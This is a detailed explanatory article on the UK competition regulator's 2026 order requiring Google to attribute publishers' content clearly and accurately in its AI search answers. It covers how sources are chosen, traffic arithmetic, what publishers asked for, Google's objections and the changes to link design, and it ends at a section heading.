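# Google's commitment to clearer source attribution in AI search answers after the UK ruling

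## How do Google's AI answers use and credit web pages?

Google Search now answers many questions with AI-generated text. AI Overviews are summaries at the top of many results pages. AI Mode is a form of Search that gives longer answers and takes follow-up questions. Both draw on other people's web pages and link to some of them. Attribution means showing which pages an answer drew on and linking to them. Searchers cannot switch AI Overviews off, as Google explains in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, but after each search they can apply a "Web" filter that shows only plain links.

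On 3 June 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, ordered Google to attribute web content clearly and accurately in these answers and to let publishers keep their content out of them. The duty to attribute took effect on 3 December 2026. The order's legal text, the *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, defines a publisher as any party that makes content available on the web, including a plumber with a site or a hobbyist with a blog as well as a newspaper.

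Publishers say they are losing visitors as AI answers spread. Whether clearer links could bring those visitors back depends partly on how Google produces the answers and chooses the links.

### From a web page to an answer

Google's guide for site owners uses the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds. Long before anyone types that question, Googlebot, the program that fetches pages for Google, crawls gardening sites, which means it visits them and copies their contents. Google stores the copies in its index, a huge catalogue that also holds signals about each page's topic and freshness. To appear in an AI answer, a page must be in the index and qualify to appear in ordinary results with a snippet (the short extract under a result's title), and the site's owner must not have excluded it from the AI features.

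Google described how its AI search features answer a question in *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, a document for site owners that was new in November 2026. Schwartz (2026) quoted the main steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. For an AI Overview, Search first runs its normal ranking. Google's systems then check that the top results are relevant to the question and pass snippets from those pages to the model.

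The model may then run further searches of its own, a step Google calls "query fan-out". For the weedy lawn, Google's examples include searches for the best weedkillers, ways to remove weeds without chemicals, and ways to prevent them. The answer to a single query may therefore draw on the results of four searches, and it can use a page about chemical-free weeding even if the user never mentioned chemicals.

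When a user asks a question, the system looks up web pages, and the model uses them to write its answer instead of relying only on what it learned earlier. Google calls this technique grounding, or retrieval-augmented generation.

Links come last, and Google can show them as small icons inside the text, as grouped source cards, or as a carousel that the user expands to see site names and article titles. An inline link sits beside the sentence it supports. Google's systems decide which links appear, and in what form, by weighing the relevance and quality signals from ordinary ranking against a clear layout and diverse sources.

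### Why the linked page may not be the source

Ordinary search results raise little question of credit because the snippet and the link belong to the same page. In an AI answer, according to a passage quoted by Schwartz, the model writes the response from the results it found "and then cites and links to the pages that support the information". Google calls this second step corroboration. The answer can therefore link to a page that supports a sentence but wasn't used to write it.

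Suppose the model receives snippets from eight gardening pages, and five of them advise cutting the grass high to shade out weeds. The answer gives this advice in nearly the same words as one small site. Any of the five pages would support it, so if the layout has room for two links and the systems favour well-ranked pages from different sites, the small site may get no link and therefore no credit for its wording. The system would still be working as Google describes, and a reader who clicks will find the advice confirmed.

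An answer may also draw on what the model learned in training. A model trained on thousands of gardening pages could produce the mowing advice without any snippet, and a supporting page would still be easy to find.

According to Google's documentation for the Gemini API, a product for software developers that is separate from Search, each inline citation contains the start and end points of a passage in the answer and the web address that goes with it. This is enough to place a link beside the right sentence, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at the words.

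"Accurate attribution" can therefore mean either that the linked page supports the claim or that the claim came from the linked page. Someone checking the answer needs only the first, but a newspaper that spent a month on an investigation will care a good deal about the second.

### Training, fine-tuning and grounding

Google's AI answers use web pages in more than one way, and the arguments between Google, publishers and the CMA depend on distinguishing these uses.

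- **Training** adjusts a model's internal settings on a very large body of material, so that it learns the patterns of language and a great many facts along the way.
- **Fine-tuning** is a further, smaller round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular task or style.
- **Grounding** leaves the model's settings alone and gives it retrieved pages to work from when a question comes in.

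If a site withdraws from grounding, Google stops using its pages for new answers within days, but withdrawing from training mostly affects future models, since a finished model keeps what it has learned. *Search generative AI control*, Google's help page on the setting that keeps a site out of AI answers, states that the setting does not affect training. Google also says there that it may still use an excluded site's content to run Search as a whole, for instance to help its systems understand the language of people's queries.

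### What a click is worth

A link gets one impression each time it is shown to a user and one click each time a user opens it. The click-through rate is clicks divided by impressions. Referral traffic is visits to a website through links on another site, in this case Google Search.

Suppose 500 people ask about weedy lawns in a week, and each sees an AI Overview with four links, one of which always leads to the same small gardening site. The site has 500 impressions. If 10 people click its link, its click-through rate is 2% and it gains 10 visits in referral traffic. The four links together have 2,000 impressions, so if they get 30 clicks in total, their joint click-through rate is 1.5%. But if nobody clicks twice, 30 of the 500 searches lead to a click, which is 6%. Some studies of AI answers count by link and others by search, so the same behaviour can produce very different percentages.

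Site owners can find their own figures in Search Console, Google's free tool for seeing how pages perform in Search. Google began adding clicks from AI answers to it on 1 December 2026. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, points out that the reports cannot show how much traffic AI has displaced. When someone reads the summary and closes the page, Search Console records an impression but no click. It does not record whether that person would have visited the gardening site without the summary.

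Publishers earn money from visits mainly through advertising and subscriptions. Advertisers pay when visitors see or click on their advertisements. At an invented rate of £20 per thousand visits, the gardening site's 10 visits bring in 20p. Most visitors never subscribe, but one who signs up at £5 a month brings in £60 over a year, as much as advertising earns from 3,000 visits. A person who learns all they need from the summary and doesn't visit the site sees neither its advertisements nor its offer to subscribe.

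The arithmetic also explains why Google and publishers can mean different things when they talk about traffic. In its guide for site owners, Google suggests that AI features may reach people "more inclined to engage with your site", to stay longer or to subscribe. If so, a site could get as much value from fewer visits. Google does not quantify this effect in the guide, and a site funded by advertising would gain less from it than one that sells subscriptions.

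Publishers have long let search engines copy their pages because search engines send them readers. The law firm Steptoe describes AI answers as "more of a one-way street", since readers who get what they need from the answer may not visit the page. News publishers have few alternatives to Google as a source of readers. In its *Consultation* (2026), the document that first proposed the order, the CMA found that Google Search and Google's Discover feed of suggested articles together supplied 37% of news publishers' online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. The figure is based on data from 13 responses by news and press publishers.

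### The UK's rules for large digital firms

The CMA can give Google an order of this kind under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose digital-markets powers it has been able to use since January 2025. Traditional competition law generally requires a regulator to show that a firm is dominant and has abused its position. Steptoe notes that the Act does not require this and is designed to let the CMA move from investigation to intervention much faster.

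The CMA decides whether a firm has strategic market status in a particular digital activity, which means that its market power there is both substantial and entrenched and that its position is strategically significant. The firm must also have revenue of at least £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide. The CMA has said that the status does not imply Google acted anti-competitively.

The CMA opened its investigation into Google's search business on 14 January 2025 and designated Google with strategic market status in general search services on 10 October 2025. Google handles more than 90% of general search queries in the UK, and over 200,000 UK firms spent more than £10 billion on its search advertising in a year, according to the CMA's *Improving the way Google delivers search services in the UK* (2026). The designation covers AI Overviews and AI Mode because they are part of Search,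 but not Google's separate chatbot, the Gemini assistant. The designation runs until 10 October 2030 unless the CMA extends or revokes it.

Designation allows the CMA to impose conduct requirements, which are legally binding rules on how the firm must behave in the designated activity, but it changes nothing by itself. The CMA writes the requirements for the individual firm, but under the Act each must serve at least one of three aims (fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency), fall within a closed list of permitted types, and be proportionate. The CMA must also consult the public and consider the likely benefits for consumers. The June 2026 order, formally the Publisher Conduct Requirement, was the first conduct requirement the CMA imposed on any company.

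### The CMA's three concerns

When the CMA opened its consultation on 28 January 2026, it named three problems with Google's use of publishers' content: too little choice, too little transparency, and ineffective attribution.

The complaint about choice arises because Google uses the same crawler, Googlebot, to gather pages for ordinary listings, AI answers and the development of AI models. A publisher that blocks Googlebot loses its place in Google Search, which the CMA did not consider a realistic option. Google offered some finer controls, but the CMA found each inadequate. The "noindex" tag keeps a page out of AI answers by removing it from Google's results altogether. The "nosnippet" tag stops AI Overviews and AI Mode from using a page's text, but it also removes the description from the page's ordinary listing. A third control, Google-Extended, covers the training of Gemini models and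 grounding in products such as the Gemini assistant, but publishers could not tell what else it covered.

To judge how "nosnippet" affects traffic, the CMA relied on Google's own research, which found that showing publishers' content in roughly this stripped-down form cut their traffic by 45%. Google published that figure in 2019, before Search had AI answers, in a blog post calling for changes to a European copyright law, so it had a reason to stress how much snippets are worth. Even a much smaller loss would make the tag a poor way for a site that depends on search to keep its content out of AI answers. The CMA also saw a competition problem, because Google could obtain content for its AI answers on terms that its rivals could not match.

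The CMA found that publishers had little information about how Google used their content in AI answers, or about what users did when they saw it there. Some publishers told the CMA that this made it harder to decide how to use Google's controls and what content to produce. Without data on clicks from AI answers, a site has no good way to estimate what it would lose by opting out of them.

The concern about attribution covered both readers and publishers. Readers need to know where a statement comes from to check whether it is true. Publishers need readers to know whose work they are reading, which the CMA tied to the value of publishers' brands and their ability to keep producing new material. The CMA's final decision, *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), lists publishers keeping "the web traffic needed to monetise content" among the expected benefits of the order as a whole, but traffic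 was not part of the reasoning about attribution.

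## What did Google promise in June 2026, and what was it ordered to do?

Google published a blog post, *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*, on 3 June 2026, the day the CMA imposed its order. In the post, Google listed changes it had already made to its links and said it was testing others, but it did not commit to clearer or more accurate attribution. That obligation comes from the order, and Google had told the CMA it was unnecessary. Some news coverage conflated the post with the order, as if Google had promised to credit its sources more clearly.

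### What Google wrote about links

Mrinalini Loew, general manager of Search Ecosystem at Google, wrote the post, according to Computer Weekly. Loew began with the popularity of the AI features (more than 2.5 billion people a month use AI Overviews, and more than a billion use AI Mode), then wrote mostly about a new opt-out control and new data for site owners.

The part about links has three bullet points, and two describe things Google had already done. It had put more inline links into its answers and added previews of the linked websites. It had also brought new subscription labels and Preferred Sources, a setting that lets people pick the sites they want to see more of, to AI Overviews and AI Mode. In the last bullet point, the only one about future work, Google says it is "continuing to experiment with a range of new link designs" to make them more useful.

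That is a weak promise, because a company can experiment with a design and then drop it. Google gave no date for any new design. It didn't say how many links an answer should carry, how visible they should be or how often they should lead to the right page, and it gave outsiders no way to measure whether the links had become "more useful". Google didn't use the word "attribution" or mention the order in its post, and wrote only that it was "engaging with regulators like the UK's Competition and Markets Authority".

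Google was more definite about its other measures. It said it was starting to test the opt-out control with some UK site owners that day and would offer it worldwide after testing. In a companion post, *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026), it launched reports that show site owners their impressions in AI features.

Google's statements about the opt-out had also become more definite over several months. In an earlier post, *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features*, Google said it was "exploring" such a control. PPC Land's *Google reacts to UK order with a Search Console AI opt-out toggle* (2026) dates that statement to January 2026. Google was developing the control by March and testing it by June, but it was still experimenting with links.

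### What reporters heard from Google

Google's statements in the day's news reports add little to the post. The Reuters story, which ARY News carried as *Google must let UK publishers opt out of AI search* (2026), bases its account of Google's position on the post. But where Google had written that it had "increased" the number of inline links, Reuters wrote that it "was also increasing" the number of links, which makes a finished change sound like a continuing one. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, in *UK allows websites to opt out of Google AI search*, quotes a statement from Loew about the opt-out control that matches the post word for word. Computer Weekly has a new comment from a Google spokesperson, which attacks the "flawed methodology" of a study of click rates and does not address how Google credits its sources.

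The San Francisco news site SFist described the change as a promise in its report *Google to add sources in AI Searches*, writing that Google had "agreed to add clearer attributions and links to sources". Later in the same report, it wrote that the CMA "ordered" Google to do this, which is the correct account.

Google opposed the rule during the consultation. According to the CMA's final decision, Google argued that an attribution requirement was unnecessary because it already had good reason to attribute, and that the CMA's proposal might leave publishers with fewer clicks. If Google complies, the regulator deserves the credit for the commitment, and the relevant terms are those in the order.

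### Paragraph 8 of the order

Those terms are in paragraph 8 of the CMA's legal notice, which has two parts.

Under the first part, Google must "take reasonable steps" to ensure that publishers' content in its AI search features is clearly and accurately attributed and that users have "a clear means to access" it. In deciding how to do this, Google is to take account of "broader end-user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity".

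Under the second part, Google must publish an explanation of the steps it takes to meet the first. It must also explain how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its AI answers.

The attribution duty is weaker than the duty to publish. Both halves of it require only "reasonable steps", so a single wrong or missing link would not by itself put Google in breach. Google must publish an explanation without any such qualification, although people can still disagree about whether the explanation is good enough.

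Paragraph 8, the binding text, describes a result and leaves the means to Google. It does not contain the word "link". The CMA's announcement, as quoted by Press Gazette, said Google must make sure content is "properly attributed, using clear links", and many reports repeated the phrase, including an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026). The difference may never matter much in practice, because a link is the obvious way to give someone access to a web page and Google's answers already contain links. Paragraph 8 also does not explicitly require Google to print a newspaper's full name beside each sentence drawn from its work.

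Alongside the order, the CMA published *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Publisher Conduct Requirement*, which explain how it interprets each paragraph of the order. Google may depart from the notes if it can demonstrate that its approach complies with the order, but it must report to the CMA on how far it has followed them.

Under the order, the published explanation is meant for publishers, though readers may benefit too. The CMA defines it as information that helps publishers decide whether to use the opt-out controls. To make that decision, a publisher needs to know what credit it will get if it stays in AI answers.

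### What is voluntary and what is law

The table sets Google's announcements of 3 June beside its legal duties.

| Subject | What Google announced | What the order requires |
|---|---|---|
| Links in AI answers | More inline links and website previews, already added; experiments with new designs | Reasonable steps towards clear, accurate attribution and a clear means of reaching the source |
| Preferred Sources and subscription labels | Already launched | Nothing specific |
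| Explanation of attribution | Nothing | Publication of Google's approach to attribution and factuality |
| Data for site owners | Impressions, by page and country; other metrics "over time" | Clear and detailed metrics on how users engage with a publisher's content, which the CMA expects to include clicks |
| Opt-out | A test with some UK site owners | Effective controls for publishers, including control over individual pages |

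No rule requires Google to have any of the individual link features. Google could remove the website previews without breaking the order, provided it still took reasonable steps towards clear attribution by other means. It could also keep every feature on the list and still fall short of the order if the links too often led to the wrong pages.

The changes were also in place before the order. *Latest documentation updates*, Google's list of changes to its guidance for site owners, shows that Preferred Sources began reaching AI Overviews and AI Mode on 27 May 2026, a week before the CMA acted. This doesn't prove that Google would have made the changes anyway, because the CMA had proposed an attribution rule in January, which gave Google a reason to move early. But Google was not yet required to make them, and the CMA still can't require them outside the UK.

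### Whose searches and whose pages

The duty covers AI answers that Google shows to anyone located in the UK, so it applies to a French tourist searching in London but not to a Londoner searching on holiday in France. The CMA considers it reasonable for Google to rely on the location that the person's device reports.

The order covers answers shown to people in the UK, wherever the publisher is based. If someone in Leeds asks how to treat a wasp sting and the answer uses pages from a Canadian hospital and an Irish newspaper, Google must attribute both clearly and accurately. The order does not apply if the person asking is in Dublin, even if the answer uses a British newspaper.

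The CMA's draft had defined a publisher as anyone who makes content available to people in the UK through Google Search. Google told the CMA it was concerned that this could also cover its use of foreign publishers' content in answers to people outside the UK. The CMA then removed the geographical test from the definition and tied the duties to the person who sees the answer.

It included foreign publishers for practical reasons. If only some publishers could withdraw from AI answers, those that did might lose traffic to rivals that had to stay in. The wide scope also means that one attribution standard applies to every page in an answer, whatever country it comes from. Google can apply the rule fairly easily because it already tracks where its users are.

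Like the designation, paragraph 8 covers the AI features inside Google Search but not the Gemini assistant. If the person in Leeds asks Gemini the wasp question, the order does not require Google to credit the hospital or the newspaper. The opt-out rules are broader. They require Google to let publishers keep their content out of Gemini as well as Search's AI features.

The order also limits its definition of protected content to what Google collects through Googlebot or another crawler doing the same job for Search. An article that reached Google only by another route, such as a direct feed under a licensing deal, would seem to fall outside paragraph 8. This makes no difference for most websites, because Google gets their pages by crawling.

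### The dates, and why so many reports said nine months

The order has two starting dates and one end date.

- **3 December 2026:** the attribution duty took effect, six months after the order. So did the duties to publish explanations and provide data, and most of the opt-out rules, including control over separate directories (sections) of a site.
- **3 March 2027:** Google must also let publishers keep individual pages out of the grounding of AI search answers.
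- **10 October 2030:** the order ends with Google's current designation, unless the CMA changes or revokes it sooner. If the CMA designates Google again, it can carry the order over, with or without changes.

Several reports gave only the longer period. Neowin's *Site owners in the UK can now opt out* said that Google had "about nine months". SFist was more careful, writing that Google reportedly had nine months "to fully comply" and that some changes would come sooner. Nine months is correct for the order as a whole, since its last requirement is due in March 2027, but the deadline for properly crediting sources is three months earlier.

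The extra three months apply only to controls for individual pages, not to links. Google told the CMA that these controls would probably take longer than six months because of the additional engineering, and the CMA allowed nine. The Financial Times and two news industry bodies, the News Media Alliance and the News Media Association, had argued that even six months was longer than necessary because the main control built on systems Google already had.

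The CMA later stated the timetable more plainly in *The publisher conduct requirement*, a short summary for publishers. It gives Google until 3 December 2026 to comply, "with an additional 3 months" for the page-level control. According to the update history on *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026), the CMA's web page for the order, the CMA added the summary on 4 August, two months after the order and too late to help the reporters who covered the announcement.

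### Google's explanation of its attribution

Google published an explanation before the deadline. Its list of documentation changes has no entry for one up to 8 September 2026. *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features*, which describes how Search writes an AI Overview and then finds pages to support it, was new in November. Google's guide for site owners now refers readers to it to learn how Google selects and shows supporting links.

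Google had described these features in public before, for example in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). The order asks for something more specific, and the CMA lists in its notes what it expects the explanation to include:

- how Google identifies which content to attribute
- what Google does to monitor the accuracy of its attributions
- what steps publishers can take to find content that Google has attributed wrongly
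- how Google ensures and measures factuality, and what it does about errors when they arise

Google gives a substantive answer to the first of these. It credits pages because they support the response, so the page that shaped the response may not get a link.

The CMA's expectations about mistakes are less consistent. In the notes, Google should tell publishers what they can do to "identify" inaccurate attribution. In the August summary, the CMA wants Google to explain how publishers can "flag inaccurate or missing attribution". The second wording is more useful to publishers because they need a way to report an answer that credits the wrong site. It also covers missing attribution, and a site that gets no credit may have more to complain about than one whose link is slightly off.

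Google's guide for site owners advises them to check their pages for factual errors and keep information up to date, so that Google represents their content accurately when it links to it. It also points them to a set of "best practices for accurate attribution". This is sensible advice for a site with an old price list, but it doesn't help a site whose page is correct and whose work Google has credited to someone else.

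Google does not have to publish how often its answers are right. The CMA dropped factuality metrics from its notes, partly because Google's rivals would not have to publish comparable figures. It now expects Google only to describe the steps it takes to check its answers.

Google may also leave out commercial information if disclosing it might significantly harm its legitimate business interests, but it must tell the CMA what it has left out and why. The CMA won't let Google withhold information merely because Google doesn't currently disclose it or because it might affect a publisher's decision to opt out.

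## How clear must attribution be under the order?

Google must take "reasonable steps" to attribute content "clearly" and "accurately", but neither the order nor its accompanying notes define those last two words. The best guide to their meaning is how the text changed between January and June 2026. Publishers asked the CMA to make its draft stricter, and Google asked it to drop the attribution duty. The CMA rewrote the duty without making it stricter or dropping it.

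### From "sufficient" to "clearly" and "accurately"

The January draft required reasonable steps towards "sufficient" attribution of any content that Google's AI search features used. In its draft notes, the CMA explained that attribution would be sufficient if it was accurate and if users had a clear means of opening any content that made a "significant contribution" to the answer. The CMA also expected attribution to be prominent, and Google was to explain publicly how it made sources "sufficiently prominent for end users to identify and access".

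In June the CMA accepted that "sufficient attribution" was ambiguous. It deleted the phrase and moved some of the detail from the notes into the order itself, so accuracy and a clear means of access became binding. It also moved in user experience, design aesthetics and source diversity, which in January it had expected to consider when judging Google's compliance. The duty on Google became firmer, but Google can now cite the order to defend a design that publishers dislike.

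The CMA removed the "significant contribution" test because the term was unclear and because it is technically hard to identify which sources contributed significantly to an answer. The final text instead covers all of the publishers' content in an AI answer, even a page that supplied half a sentence. But it no longer identifies which pages most need a link, whereas the test had required that users be able to open the pages that contributed significantly.

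The CMA also removed the reference to prominence. In a footnote that seems to refer to it, the CMA says that "the point is now clear" from the order. That overstates the order's clarity, because the word "prominent" does not appear in it, and a link can be clear to anyone who looks for it and still be easy to miss. The British Copyright Council's *Tender steps in the right direction* describes the order as requiring "a link that is easy to spot", which may well be what the CMA wants but is stronger than the order's wording.

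The CMA added a note on the purpose of the duty. It considers that compliance would ensure "meaningful attribution" and so help people assess and trust what they read. The note describes the result of complying but doesn't explain how to comply, so it is not a definition. However, it gives publishers an argument against links that hardly anyone notices, because such links help few readers assess what they read.

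### What publishers asked for

Publishers worried that readers could miss attribution even when it was accurate. The News Media Association, whose members publish around 900 UK news titles, wanted the CMA to replace "sufficient" with "prominent" and to define the term for AI answers. It wanted an inline link directly to the publisher's content wherever a sentence or a substantial part of an answer draws on it.

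To make compliance measurable, the association also wanted Google to tell publishers how often it credited their content and how much it had relied on that content for grounding. A newspaper could then learn, for example, that Google had used its pages in 1,000 answers and linked to them in 300.

The Financial Times also asked for prominent attribution, designed to encourage people to visit the source. It wanted the attribution to be accurate "to the text of the source", which would seem to cover an answer that links to the right article but misstates what it says.

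DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, called the word "sufficiently" vague. At a minimum, it wanted attribution to appear close to the content it credits, with appropriate prominence and visibility. It also pointed out that publishers cannot rely on the duty if they don't know when Google has used their content without credit, and it asked for figures on such use.

The BBC proposed the most specific standard, which was the publisher's logo plus "blue links" or whatever replaces them. The BBC, which UK households fund through a licence fee, distinguished branding from the kind of credit that makes people willing to pay. Its research found that it gets significant credit when people use its content on its own services. A logo in a Google answer shows readers where the information came from but leaves them on Google. The BBC wanted the CMA to write this standard into the rules so that Google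 could not weaken it in the name of innovation.

According to the CMA, many others, including Guardian Media Group, wanted the order to use the word "prominent", set a minimum standard or give more direction on what "sufficient" meant. The CMA agreed that the draft was too vague, but it would not prescribe a design. It reasoned that people can legitimately disagree about the best way to attribute content, and that a fixed design could make Search worse for users or hinder innovation.

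That is a good argument against a rule about logos but a weaker one against "prominent", which, much like "clearly", describes a result and leaves the design to Google. In January the CMA accepted that subtle attribution makes people less likely to click, although it relied mainly on what publishers had told it. The CMA gave no separate reason in its final decision for leaving out "prominent".

DMG Media's problem also remains. The CMA expects Google to give publishers data on where it attributes their content and how often people click through to it, but does not ask for a count of the answers that used their content without a link.

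### Google's objections and the CMA's answers

Google argued that it already had good reason to attribute properly, because poor links send publishers less traffic and may lead them to withdraw their pages, which Google needs for its AI answers. The new opt-out control makes withdrawal easier, which strengthens that incentive. Google also told the CMA there was no evidence that its attribution fell short of any market standard. It predicted side disputes with publishers who would simply prefer a different kind of link.

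The CMA agreed that an opt-out would push Google towards better attribution, but it did not think this would be enough. It cited Google's scale, how fast the AI features change, and the importance of the issue to publishers and users.

The News Media Association's comments on the opt-out give a more concrete reason to doubt the incentive. If only a few publishers use the control, Google can replace their content with someone else's. Google loses very little when a regional newspaper withdraws over a missing link but ten other sites report the same facts. A publisher that cannot see when Google has left out its name also has no reason to withdraw.

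Google's second objection was to the "significant contribution" test. It gave the example of someone asking for the population of London, where its systems may look up the cities in both the UK and Canada, then discard the Canadian results. Google argued that the Canadian pages had "contributed" in a loose sense, and that to be sure of complying it might have to show dozens of irrelevant or unreliable sources. In its view, users would then trust the answers less, publishers' reputations would suffer, and publishers could get fewer clicks.

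The London example is not very convincing, because a page that the model discards has hardly made a *significant* contribution. A harder case is when the model has seen six pages that state the same fact, since there may be no way to tell which of them shaped the sentence. The CMA conceded the technical difficulty and dropped the test, but it could have kept a narrower version, such as one limited to facts that appear on only one of the pages retrieved. Google did not put a figure on the lost clicks.

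Google's third objection was to the factuality metrics, which the CMA had wanted it to publish to help publishers decide whether to opt out. Google said the metrics would help rivals copy its methods and bad actors game its systems, and would be of no practical use to publishers. It added that publication could harm it in markets such as AI assistants, where it said it does not have entrenched market power. Instead, it offered to give the CMA an initial report after 12 months.

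When it dropped the metrics, the CMA said it had seen no evidence that Google's answers were less factual than those of comparable services. This is awkward for publishers, who would need evidence such as Google's error rates to show otherwise.

The BBC had asked for metrics for each publisher, and ideally for each page, which was more detail than the draft offered. It could not have worked out from an overall error rate how often Google misreported BBC journalism. Under the final notes, the BBC will get neither an overall rate nor the detailed metrics.

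### How much room the qualifiers leave Google

The order requires only "reasonable steps", so to find a breach, the CMA would probably have to identify a reasonable step that Google did not take. The CMA has set no maximum error rate or minimum number of links.

Google can also rely on what it was doing before the order. The CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* requires it to report any changes it has made and any existing practices that ensure compliance. Google could therefore report that its current links already meet the standard and that it has changed little. The CMA can disagree, but it would need to say what further steps would be reasonable.

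The other three qualifiers affect different design choices.

- **End-user experience** gives Google a reason to limit the number of links and to put some of them behind a tap. A paragraph with a dozen links is hard to read on a phone. But users must still have a "clear means" of reaching the source, so a link that takes several taps to find would be difficult to defend.
- **Design aesthetics** gives Google a reason to prefer a small icon to a publisher's name, or a row of matching cards to a row of logos. The CMA does not define the term, and a regulator will struggle to prove that a company is wrong about what looks good.
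- **Source diversity** affects which sites get the links. If the three best supporting pages all belong to one newspaper, Google may link to one of them and give the other places to different publishers. Smaller sites may gain from this at the newspaper's expense.

In January the CMA said it would expect to consult Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, when assessing how Google had balanced these three considerations. Ofcom has duties to protect media plurality, the range of independent news sources available to the public. The final notes do not mention Ofcom, but they do not prevent the CMA from consulting it.

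The CMA's wording requires attribution to be clear and accurate and to "also reflect" the three considerations, so the considerations do not cancel the main duty. Google can use them to justify fewer, smaller or differently placed links, but it would find it much harder to use them to justify a link to a page that contradicts the sentence beside it.

### One answer, twelve pages

An invented example shows how much the standards differ. A homeowner asks Google whether a heat pump is worth installing in an old house. The model receives snippets from twelve pages and writes a five-sentence answer.

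1. Heat pumps can work in old houses, but insulation matters. Six advice sites all make this point.
2. Installation costs fall within a certain range. A trade body's page supplied the lower figure and a consumer magazine the higher one.
3. Many installers fit pumps of the wrong size. This comes from one newspaper's investigation.
4. A grant is available. This comes from a government page.
5. Some homes need planning permission. This comes from a council's page.

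The twelfth page is about heat-pump tumble dryers, and the model ignored it.

The table compares the aims of the CMA's two versions and the News Media Association's proposal. Under both CMA versions, Google would only have to take reasonable steps towards the aim.

| Pages | January draft | Final order | News Media Association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six advice sites | Unclear, since no single site was essential | Probably enough to link to one or two | Visible inline links to all six, if the sentence draws on all six |
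| Trade body and magazine | A clear way to open both | Clear, accurate attribution, with no specific test for when both need a link | Visible inline links to both |
| Newspaper investigation | A clear way to open it | Clear, accurate attribution, but possibly through another page that repeats the finding | A visible inline link to the newspaper |
| Government and council pages | A clear way to open both | Clear, accurate attribution | Visible inline links to both |
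| Tumble-dryer page | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The draft implies at least five links, because five pages each supplied something that no other page did. The association's proposal, read literally, could produce eleven links in five sentences. If Google also had to meet the BBC's standard, each link would need a logo. Google's warning about clutter is somewhat persuasive here. DMG Media's wording would be more workable, since it covers where the credit appears and how visible it is but doesn't set a number of links.

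The final order doesn't specify a number of links either. Google could show four or five, group the rest in a panel and reasonably argue that it had complied.

The newspaper could lose the most under the new wording. Suppose Google links the third sentence to a home-improvement blog that repeated the newspaper's findings. The blog was not among the twelve pages, but Google's systems found it when searching for pages to support the finished answer. A reader who clicks will see that the sentence is correct, but the newspaper will get nothing.

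Under the draft, the newspaper had a strong complaint. Its article made a significant contribution, so users should have had a clear way to open it. Under the final order, Google could argue that the link is accurate because the blog supports the sentence. It might also point out that the draft covered content "when used in" AI features, while the order covers content "in" them, which Google could read as meaning only the content it displays.

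The newspaper would have a good reply, because the CMA wrote in its final decision that the duty would help users understand "what sources informed" an AI answer, and the blog did not inform this one. The CMA also wrote that publishers could be confident of attribution where Google used their content. The change from "when used in" to "in" may just be tidier drafting, and the CMA does not say it meant to narrow the duty. Still, the order does not settle the question, and the newspaper would first have to find out that Google had used its article.

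### Why there is no complaints process

A publisher in that position might want to report the mistake and have Google correct it. Before the consultation, Iconic Media, a local news publisher, asked the CMA for a quick way to report misleading uses of its content and a rapid correction process. It said checking AI answers by hand was impossible at scale. Guardian Media Group also wanted publishers to be able to request corrections, as did the press regulator Impress in its *Response to the Competition and Market Authority's (CMA) Consultation*, submitted jointly with four groups representing publishers.

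Google already has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons below its AI answers, and anyone who clicks thumbs-down can select "Not factually correct". Google told the CMA that it receives hundreds of thousands of these responses a day worldwide. It uses them in aggregate to guide improvements to its systems. The CMA recognised that this is not a two-way channel for publishers and that they cannot see the data Google collects.

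Even so, the CMA decided that a dedicated process would be more onerous than necessary. Google's index covers billions of websites, and in principle a substantial share of them could complain. AI answers also vary from one search to the next, so Google may be unable to reproduce the answer a publisher complains about. Even if it can, it may have no simple way to correct a single answer, because the model generates a new one each time.

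These difficulties are real, but the first depends on how the process works. In January the CMA suggested a simpler process, in which site owners could give a reason, such as a factual error, when they used Search Console to block a page from AI answers. Only verified owners can block pages this way, so Google could tell their complaints apart from those of ordinary users. The CMA did not require this process in June.

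Instead, the CMA pointed to the thumbs buttons and the opt-out. A publisher that is still unhappy can withdraw the affected page, although Google does not have to offer that control until March 2027. Withdrawal may help a publisher whose article Google keeps misquoting, but not the newspaper in the example, which wants credit for its investigation and would be removing the page it wants Google to link to. Google told the CMA that withdrawing individual pages would not necessarily fix systematic errors, because its answers vary.

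The CMA's August summary is a little more helpful because it refers more broadly to flagging wrong or missing attribution. Under that wording, the newspaper should at least be able to find out where to report the missing link. But the summary is a guide to the order and did not change it, and the CMA's page for the order lists no matching revision to the notes.

Flagging a mistake also does not entitle a publisher to a correction. Neither the order nor the CMA's summary requires Google to reply to a report, meet a deadline or explain why it has left a link as it is. Publishers can also take their concerns to the CMA, which invites them in its summary to describe their experience of Google's changes by email or through their trade associations.

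## What has changed in the way links appear?

Between 2025 and December 2026, Google moved more links into the text of its AI answers, added labels for sites that a reader subscribes to or prefers, and placed rows of news headlines inside some answers. It had announced most of these changes before the CMA's order of 3 June 2026. Google did not say how many links a typical answer now contains, and outside measurements are hard to reconcile with its announcements and each other.

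### From side panels to inline links

In 2025, AI Overviews on a computer showed the summary on the left and a panel of links on the right. On a phone, readers opened the same links by tapping small site icons at the top right of the answer. Google's post *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* introduced this layout and described a test of links within the text. Google also showed links in scrollable rows of cards, called carousels, and as small icons beside sentences.

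The panel showed which sites Google had linked to, but readers had to guess which site supported which sentence. Icons beside the sentences connected each sentence to its source but didn't name the site.

Google updated the links in AI Mode in December 2025, according to Search Engine Land's *Google updates links in AI Mode and expands Web Guide test*. It also expanded a test of Web Guide, which uses a version of Google's Gemini model to group web links by the part of the user's question they cover. Web Guide gives links a much bigger role than an AI Overview does, because its AI mainly arranges pages for people to visit.

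In February 2026, Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reported that Google was redesigning the links in its AI answers and had acknowledged concerns about traffic. The redesigned links reached the public in May.

### Five changes on 6 May 2026

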